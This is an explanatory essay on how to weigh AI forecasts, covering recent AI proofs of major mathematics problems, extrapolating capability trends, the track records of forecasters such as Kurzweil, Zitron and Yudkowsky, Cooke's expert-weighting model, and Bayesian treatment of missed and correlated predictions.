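The agents' proof also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The two had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents overcame that last obstacle, at a computing cost that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put at several million dollars.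 The result shows that a large and expensive group of agents, with some human direction, could finish a proof that leading mathematicians had not been able to finish, but not that AI would have found the strategy without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a week after Patel's essay, so it can't have contributed to the change of mind, but it is useful as a later check. In a proof of 17 million lines, the code might prove something slightly different from what mathematicians meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses this concern. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

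Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, but in its 265-page second draft he still had to assume thirteen steps of the argument. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true well before they understand why.

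The choice of problem matters too, because a forecaster could pick out AI's successes just as people pick out Simon's failures. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He considered the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala had also used it in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, so enthusiasts did not choose it after the fact.

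But the Riemann proof is no evidence that AI can do such work alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Whether AI could ever solve a Millennium problem is a separate question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discussed it with the mathematician Daniel Litt in the months before Navier–Stokes was solved. The answer is now yes, regardless of any wrong predictions made in 1960.

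### What present results leave open

Nobody has yet observed what AI will do in 2030, so forecasters still need the old record to predict it, whatever recent tests show.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) examines the view that AI will soon automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world. Williams notes that each part of this view combines a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about speed and scale. The mathematical results are strong evidence about direction, but two forecasters can accept all of them and still disagree by many years about when these changes will happen.

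A measured trend shows how easily this happens. The speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk given around 2025 at an MIT research centre, said that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Extending the line gave a 50% success rate on a full day's intellectual work by early 2027. Suppose a forecaster accepts that date and wants to know when AI will manage tasks that take a person a working year. A year of about 2,000 hours is 250 times as long as an eight-hour day, which means roughly eight more doublings:

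| If the time horizon doubles every | Eight doublings take | Year-long tasks arrive in about |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 28 months | 2029 |
| 7 months | 56 months | 2031 |
| 14 months | 112 months | 2036 |

All three forecasts start from the same ability in 2027 and differ only in how fast they assume it will grow. Tests of current models can't establish which rate will hold for the next decade. Repeated doubling can also stop, as Brooks's iPod example shows.

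Progress may also be much faster in some fields than in others. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton points out that a computer can easily check mathematics, just as it can check who won a board game. Researchers have historically needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI in fields like these. Hilton therefore thought that AI might far surpass people at mathematics well before it could automate most work. He deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which Patel's dates depend on, so the two forecasts may not conflict.

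Real-world effects are even harder to infer from a test. Quanta Magazine notes that the Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations treat a fluid as endlessly divisible and real fluids consist of molecules.

### Early optimists had working programs too

The most serious historical objection is that the optimists of the 1950s and 1960s also argued from what they had seen. By 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and found a neater proof than the book's for one of them. This proved wrong anyone who had said that machines could never prove theorems, and Luu's maxim would have favored Simon.

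When Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of AI would be "substantially" solved within a generation, he was reasoning from working programs. In the same passage, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, he first listed what machines could already do, including playing games, learning to play them, handling abstract mathematical problems and dealing with ordinary language. All of this was true to some degree.

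Many early researchers mistakenly believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that whoever fully understood chess would find them and could then apply them elsewhere. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, found a field in "explosive growth" and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later, he recalled, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", because the methods behind them didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems.

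A forecaster can therefore fully accept the screening-off argument about present systems and still suspect Patel of repeating the early researchers' mistake. They extrapolated from chess to intelligence in general, much as Patel extrapolates from mathematics to AI research and then to every field.

People who trust the recent evidence can answer that today's demonstrations differ in kind from earlier ones. Their best evidence is that AI has now solved problems that no human had solved, whereas the Logic Theorist found proofs of theorems that Whitehead and Russell had proved in print more than forty years earlier. Hillis complained that methods that worked on easy problems failed on hard ones, but Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were among the hardest problems in mathematics. His objection is therefore much weaker within mathematics, though it still applies to the step from mathematics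 to other fields.

The breadth of current systems supports that step. Minsky's list described separate programs, and one that played checkers could not process a sentence of English. Today one general-purpose model can attempt every task on the list. Patel adds that methods developed for one purpose have repeatedly been useful for others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple programming. This history makes it more plausible that skill in mathematics will carry over to other tasks than it ever was for skill in chess. But Patel also says that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything, so they do not yet do well across the range of tasks they can attempt.

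Forecasters today can extrapolate from a long series of measurements and soon check whether they were right, whereas forecasters in the 1960s had only a handful of demonstrations. The MIT speaker's extrapolation has held up, since by December 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports forecasts a year or two ahead for the kinds of task that testers measure, although those tasks may be tidier than real work. It gives much less support to a forecast for 2035.

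Commercial success is the weakest of the replies, because expert systems had it in the 1980s and did not bring human-level AI within reach. One of them, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and nearly every major American corporation was using or investigating the technology. Paying customers show only that a system is useful for the job it does.

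One commercial use of AI, building better AI, does bear on Patel's forecast. R1 could configure a computer, but it could not help anyone design a better R1. Patel reports that over the summer of 2026, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies rely on AI, but not how much faster they progress because of it.

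METR's assessment is better evidence on that point because it comes from outside evaluators who spent three months working inside Anthropic. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Their report led others to reconsider their dates too, including the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) includes their new forecasts. Because these forecasters were responding to the same report, their revisions don't independently confirm one another. Not everyone who followed the news arrived at Patel's dates, either. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one guest gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029,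 and the other gave more than 50%.

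## The case for judging each forecaster by their own record

The failure rate of AI forecasters since the 1950s can't help a listener choose between the two guests in Patel's debate, because both are AI forecasters. People who hold a third view of past failures think "AI predictions" is too broad a reference class, and that particular people, groups and methods should be judged by their own records. They would count Simon's missed deadlines against Simon, and perhaps against people who reason as he did, but hardly at all against someone who has made twenty dated forecasts and got most of them right.

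### Trusting a group that was early

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) describes a change of mind of this kind. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference dominated by talk of AI risk. The people Matthews met there included Chris Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Matthews wrote an article for Vox worrying that a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could have helped the world's poorest. Matthews now calls the article's mistake extremely obvious.

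Matthews has since reconsidered two rules of thumb. The first was that mainstream institutions would react to a real danger, so computer scientists would issue joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would prepare for a shock. None of this was happening in 2015, but Matthews now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than they seemed. The second was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but thought an AI that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination. Matthews still considers such speculation risky and points to the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists.

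Matthews now trusts the people who raised these concerns much more, partly because of their recent short-range forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, made predictions for 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate. Their main error was greatly underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* surprised people with its fast timelines, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

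This trust has limits. Matthews remains extremely sceptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and doesn't expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon. In 2015 Matthews would have dismissed the growth forecasts outright, but now would listen to the argument for them.

That seems about the right amount of trust, because Matthews singled out this group after it had turned out to be right. Suppose that in 2015 fifty small circles of enthusiasts were each convinced that a different technology would change the world, and each had a 5% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Forecasts people make after being singled out are a fairer test, so the 2025 predictions are better evidence than the 2015 bet on AI. Matthews also has a stake in the matter, as an employee of the grantmaker formerly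 called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

The group was right that AI would improve quickly and matter a lot. Its members never agreed on how dangerous AI would be, and in one forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not predict their views on long-term risk. The group's record is therefore a better reason to trust its members on next year's AI investment than on the chance of a catastrophe.

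### A sceptic's record

Luu applied the same kind of test to Zitron in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to and removed predictions that could not fail. Luu judged the remaining predictions, and the reasoning behind them, to be generally wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion the next. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

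Zitron didn't attach probabilities to these predictions, so Luu inferred them from his language and read several as near-certainties. If Luu read them correctly, even a few misses suggest that Zitron was overconfident, because a well-calibrated person who makes twenty independent predictions at 99% has less than a 2% chance of getting two or more wrong. But Zitron writes in an angry, exaggerated style, so a reader can only guess what odds he would have accepted in a bet.

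Luu also had to decide which predictions to count. Other critics say Zitron wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise more. Luu left this prediction out instead of scoring it as a hit, because a company that spends more than it earns almost always has to do one or the other.

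The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) gives Zitron more credit for his starting point. In 2024 many companies were barely using AI, and it was reasonable to wonder whether models would improve enough to pay for themselves. That summer Zitron went further and wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The cost of running a model as good as GPT-4 has since fallen by a factor of about 1,000. Zitron didn't change his conclusion, but by 2026 he relied less on the business case and more on accusations that AI companies were lying about their revenue.

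The Argument also maintains that there is a serious case for an AI bubble, which Zitron fails to make. For instance, developers may be replacing models before earning back the cost of training them. Zitron's misses are a reason to give his next forecast little weight. But "AI sceptics" is as broad a category as "AI predictions", so his record shouldn't count against an analyst who doubts AI companies' finances on better grounds.

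*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. He had earlier written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", while standing by the prediction in question. Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after late 2025 either can't fail or haven't yet come due.

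### How one futurist scored both 86% and 7%

Luu had been just as hard on optimists in the 2022 review of futurists. The best known of them, Ray Kurzweil, had claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%. Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%.

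Some of the gap comes from these being different sets of predictions. Luu used the Wikipedia list because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% figure. The list leaves out Kurzweil's correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and his incorrect 2001 prediction that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

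The rest of the gap exists because Luu scored predictions as written, which meant every part had to be true by the stated date.

| Kurzweil's prediction | For | Luu's mark | What another scorer might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books | 2009 | Wrong | Book-sized computers were in use |
| Neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 2019 | Wrong | Neural nets were |
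| Some humans have computers implanted in their bodies | 2019 | Wrong | Cochlear implants count |
| People can give their computers spoken commands | 2009 | Correct | The technology worked poorly |
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | Left out as undefined | True on a simple count |

The rule that every part must be true greatly lowers the measured accuracy of long predictions. Suppose each prediction has five parts, and each part has an independent 80% chance of coming true. A forecaster would score about 80% if the parts were marked separately, but only about 33% (0.8⁵) if each prediction were marked as a whole.

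Luu's rule is clear, but Luu did not always follow it. Kurzweil wrote only that "some humans" would have implants, and Luu marked this wrong because implants were not as common as Kurzweil's broader vision implied. A more generous reader could raise the score well above 7%, but reaching 86% would be hard because Kurzweil also predicted household robots everywhere and computers doing most of the driving by 2019.

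Other people's scores for Kurzweil fell in between. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of AI predictions, recruited volunteers to rate Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. The write-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*, called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and pointed out that even 30% would be far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. Armstrong later organised ratings of 105 predictions about 2019. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but Luu noted that only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true" if you average the ratings for each one. However, a few harsh raters can pull the average below "true" for a prediction that most raters accept.

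Comparing forecasters under a single rule is more useful than any of these percentages alone. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and the software engineer Steve Yegge about 50%. Under a looser rule that rewards being roughly right, Yegge would get seven or eight out of nine. Luu thought the forecasters' methods explained much of the difference. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Kurzweil based his life-expectancy forecast on the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Yegge wrote about the software industry, which he knew well, and criticised his own misses.

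Luu chose the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked Yegge from memory as someone who had predicted well. This raises the same concern about hindsight as Matthews's trust in the AI risk community. Luu responds that Yegge kept predicting accurately after Luu first noticed him.

The 86% figure also shows why it matters who scores the forecasts. Diamandis, who publicised it, had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the university charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

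### Partial credit

Scorers with a stake can at least show their work. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its editors grade them in public a year later and give a reason for each verdict. Of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018, they count 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partials, which were roughly right but failed a specific condition. The score depends on what a reader does with the partials:

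| Treatment of partials | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave out | 59% | 40% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 70% |

The editors publish the first two figures for the full set. Half of their ten predictions from 2025 were partials, so their score for that year ranges from a very poor 20% under the strictest rule to 70% under the loosest, which is slightly better than their average.

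None of the four rules can show whether the editors forecast well, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. The editors say most of their predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu reviewed them, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. A listener can learn from Caplan that a wild claim is probably wrong, but his method would never identify a major change until it was almost certain. The two records would be easier to compare if the predictions included probabilities.

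The State of AI Report's misses had more to do with timing than direction, according to its editors. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The editors marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. The forecast would have helped a government plan its chip supply, even though an investor who needed the date was right to discount it.

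The editors also break their record down by topic, as people who hold the third view would want. On predictions made up to 2024, they scored 75% for industry and 38% for geopolitics. The geopolitics score is based on only four predictions, so changing one miss to a hit would raise it to 63%.

### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but Garfinkel (2022) examined Yudkowsky's earlier ones in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson,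 he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and soon transform the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, though Garfinkel acknowledged that the forecast from the debate had not strictly failed.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently. He wrote that people should still read Yudkowsky's arguments but shouldn't defer to his estimates more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century.

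One objection is that the oldest examples are irrelevant because Yudkowsky was so young. He has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the current one, since both predict near-certain disaster from an emerging technology. He also thought that Yudkowsky's published reflections on his early work dealt with a different mistake, his failure to see how hard making AI safe would be. The resemblance makes the old forecast more relevant than an ordinary youthful error, but it is only one case.

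The examples were also hand-picked, as Garfinkel acknowledged. Garfinkel considered this fair because many readers already thought highly of Yudkowsky and knew about his successes, but later regretted not explaining how the examples were found. Hand-picked misses can show that Yudkowsky's judgment about technology isn't nearly infallible, but they can't show that he is less reliable than researchers whose old forecasts nobody has searched. Hanson, for example, also has an apparent miss from the 2008 debate, in which he praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

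Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Ngo thought the main reason to defer to anyone on such questions is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that exact probabilities matter much less.

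Another researcher, Rohin Shah, answered that the probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to make decisions now. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If so, preventing human extinction from an engineered pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one in 10,000 possible futures. If the chance is 50%, it makes a lasting difference in half of them, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo responded that a funder should divide money among several worldviews instead of adopting anyone's number. Shah pointed out that the funder would then have to choose the shares, and that cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money.

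Ngo and Shah were partly talking about different skills. Yudkowsky saw early that AI risk was worth studying, which is a good reason to read what he writes next but much weaker evidence that his probabilities are right. His failed forecasts are direct evidence of how accurate those probabilities are.

### Turning records into weights

So far, every judgment about how much to trust someone has been informal. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to calculate it, known as the classical model, and set it out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. It works as follows:

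1. An analyst writes seed questions, which ask for quantities that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.
2. For each quantity, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It runs from 0 to 1.
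4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, sets the result to zero for anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining results so that they add up to 100%.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With p as the expected share for each band and s as the actual share, the analyst measures the mismatch by adding up s × ln(s/p) over the bands, then multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. The analyst looks up the result in a chi-squared table, with three degrees of freedom, to get the calibration score. For the information score, the analyst adds up p × ln(p/r) over the bands, where r is the share of the plausible range that each band covers, and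 averages over the questions.

Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Cara, each answer twenty seed questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. For simplicity, each expert's ranges always have the same width and sit in the middle of the plausible range. The cut-off is 0.05.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
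| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| Low-to-high range, as a share of the plausible range | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Information score | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Final weight | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Ben gives narrow ranges, but the true value falls outside them eight times instead of the expected two, so he fails the cut-off. Cara's ranges are so wide that the true value never falls outside them. This lowers her calibration score as well as her information score, because the true value should sometimes fall outside a calibrated expert's ranges.

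Now the analyst asks about something nobody knows, such as whether AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030. If Ana's answer implies a 30% chance, Ben's 90% and Cara's 50%, the simple average is 57%. The weighted average is 0.92 × 30% + 0.08 × 50%, or about 32%.

The result depends heavily on the number of seed questions. If Ben had answered only ten and missed in the same proportions (2, 3, 3 and 2), his calibration score would have been 0.10. He would have passed the cut-off, and his narrow ranges would have given him more weight than Cara had in the table. With only ten questions, the analyst can't confidently tell an overconfident expert from an unlucky one.

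Few AI forecasters have answered even ten comparable questions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential forecasting models among the field's main weaknesses. The State of AI Report has an unusually long record of 69 predictions, but they don't include ranges or probabilities, so an analyst couldn't use them as seed answers.

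Seed questions also have to resemble the question the analyst cares about. Analysts can find plenty for next year's AI investment or benchmark scores, because such questions resolve quickly and tournament panels already answer them in a common format. For the date of an intelligence explosion, the closest available seed questions are short-range ones about the pace of AI research. To weigh Patel's two guests this way, a listener would need both to have answered the same set of those questions over several years. The listener would also have to assume that skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to a kind of event that has never happened.

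## How to calculate what a missed prediction should change

Cooke's weights require many questions with known answers. A listener who knows only that a forecaster has missed once can still use Bayes' rule to work out how much that miss should matter.

### One missed forecast, step by step

Suppose that Dana, an invented forecaster, gives a 90% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test next year. A listener considers two possibilities. If Dana is reliable, events that she gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. If she is uninformative, they happen only 20% of the time, which is the base rate for events of this kind. The listener thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and so believes the new claim to this extent:

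0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

The listener then learns that one of Dana's earlier 90% forecasts was wrong. A reliable forecaster is wrong on such forecasts 10% of the time and an uninformative one 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 80, or 1/8.

- Odds that Dana is reliable: 1 : 1 × 1/8 = 1 : 8, or about 11%
- Belief in her new claim: 1/9 × 90% + 8/9 × 20% ≈ 28%

Next, a developer publishes results on a related task. The listener judges them eight times as probable if the system is going to pass the test as if it isn't. The results are also independent of Dana's claim, meaning that if we already knew whether the system would pass, learning that she had made the claim wouldn't change how probable the results are. A belief of 28% is odds of 5 to 13, and 55% is odds of 11 to 9.

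- With the earlier miss: 5 : 13 × 8 = 40 : 13, or about 75%
- Without it: 11 : 9 × 8 = 88 : 9, or about 91%

Because of the miss, the listener's belief was 27 percentage points lower before the results came out, but only about 15 points lower afterwards. Further misses could not lower it much more. Even if the listener became certain that Dana was uninformative, they would start from the base rate of 20%, and the same results would raise that to 67%. A bad record therefore lowers the starting point without cancelling strong new evidence. To end up below 67%, the listener would need some reason to treat Dana's confidence as evidence against the prediction.

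The rest of her record matters too. Each 90% forecast that comes true multiplies the odds that she is reliable by 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. Nine hits and one miss would put those odds at nearly 95,000 to 1, since a reliable forecaster should miss about one in ten. If a critic reported only the miss from those ten, the listener would put the chance that she is reliable at 11%.

The example is also more extreme than real life, because most forecasters are neither reliable nor useless. Suppose the listener adds a third, equally likely possibility, that Dana's 90% events happen 60% of the time. The listener is then 57% confident in her new claim at the start, 38% after the miss and 83% after seeing the published results. The miss lowers confidence less than it did with two possibilities because the third remains almost as likely as before, at about 31%, and if it is true, her claims are still somewhat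 informative.

### Judging a forecaster before the outcome is known

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2035, so listeners often judge it by whether it fits what they already believe. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) distinguishes this from learning how far to trust a source by comparing its claims with outcomes. Judging by one's own beliefs can be rational. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that the reader begins to suspect a scam. In their model, a person updates by Bayes' rule but gives some weight to the possibility that the information was not produced in the way the source described, so a surprising message changes the person's beliefs about both the source and the world.

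Two listeners can draw opposite conclusions about a forecaster from the same claim. Suppose a good forecaster predicts 90% of the events that will happen and wrongly predicts 10% of those that won't, while a bad one says "yes" half the time regardless. Both listeners start out 50% confident that the forecaster is good, then hear the forecaster say "yes". A listener who thought the event 5% likely would expect a good forecaster to say "yes" only 14% of the time (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10%). That is less often than a bad one would, so the listener's confidence drops to 22%. A listener who thought the event 80% likely would expect a good forecaster to say "yes" 74% of the time, so that listener's confidence rises to 60%.

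Neither listener has made a mistake so far. But if the first listener then cites the forecaster's poor reliability as another reason to doubt the event, that listener counts the original doubt twice. An outcome is a better test of the forecaster's reliability because it doesn't depend on what the listener believed beforehand.

### Ten misses from one mistake

Now suppose Dana has missed ten 90% forecasts. A listener who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 1/8 ten times and concludes that she has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being reliable.

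But perhaps Dana derived all ten forecasts from one assumption, that computer chips would keep getting faster at the old rate, and was 90% confident of it. When the assumption failed, every forecast failed. That would happen to a reliable forecaster one time in ten, the same as for a single forecast, so the ten misses count as one and the chance that she is reliable is still 11%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, discusses a discount for reports that share an origin. If m reports have errors with correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, they are worth this many independent reports:

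m ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The formula is exact when the errors follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation. For forecasts that simply hit or miss, it is only a rule of thumb. Applied to Dana's ten misses, it gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Ten misses count as | Chance that Dana is reliable | Belief in her next 90% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | One in a billion | 20% |
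| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.06% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 7% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 28% |

If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand misses would count for less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found similar limits for estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and called them "remarkably low".

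Overcounting has little effect on the listener's belief in Dana's next claim, which can't fall below 20%, but it greatly delays her recovery. If the listener counts one miss, Dana needs two hits in a row to be more likely than not reliable. If the listener counts ten, she needs fourteen. Overcounting also obscures the fact that the misses are evidence against the assumption about chips. A new forecast that doesn't use that assumption deserves to be judged afresh.

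People overlook the shared origins of estimates even when someone has explained them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round the true number was 250, and four computers estimated 179, 295, 288 and 277, which average about 260. One group of participants saw those four numbers. Another saw the first computer's 179 and then its average with each of the other estimates (237, 234 and 228). This second group could have worked out the original four estimates, but a plain average of the numbers they saw is about 219, because the low first estimate is included in all of them.

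Participants in the second group tended either to solve the problem fully or to average the messages without adjusting for the repetition. This mistake almost disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the number of messages to two, and it became rare when participants saw both versions of the problem. Most people could do the arithmetic once they noticed the repetition.

Language models can multiply reports far more easily than people can. Bara had a model read invented documents and report what they showed, in more than 20,000 calls, then combined the reports as if they were independent. The combined ranges contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the ranges had become far too narrow. Similar wording didn't reliably show which reports shared an origin. The results of a program that grouped similar reports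 changed a lot when the reports were written differently, but hardly at all when Bara quadrupled the number of independent sources behind them.

The same caution applies when forecasts agree. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues call the methods independent and think their agreement strengthens the signal. It does somewhat, but researchers, traders and modellers had all seen ChatGPT, which came out between the two rounds. If the three methods had a correlation of 0.6, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

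### Counting a benchmark twice

In Dana's example, the published results were independent of her claim. If they were instead benchmark scores, and Dana gave her 90% because she had read them, the listener would have only one piece of evidence, received both directly and through Dana.

The base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The scores have a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 67%. If Dana knows nothing else, the listener should stop there. A listener who had already gone up to 55% because of her claim, and then multiplied the odds by 8 for the scores, would count the scores twice and reach 91%. With the earlier miss on Dana's record, the same mistake gives 75%. A good reputation makes double counting worse, because the listener gives more weight to a claim that already reflects the scores.

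If Dana also knows something the scores don't show, such as how well similar scores have predicted success in the past, her claim adds evidence and the right answer is above 67%. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the more general problem of combining opinions from experts who share some of their information. It helps to ask forecasters what probability they would have given before the scores came out. If Dana had said 90% a month earlier, without hints of the results, the listener could combine that estimate with the scores and arrive at 91%.

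### What seventy years without AGI should change

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, so far without success. Forecasters can treat each year since then as a failed attempt and ask how much these failures should lower their estimate of the chance of success next year.

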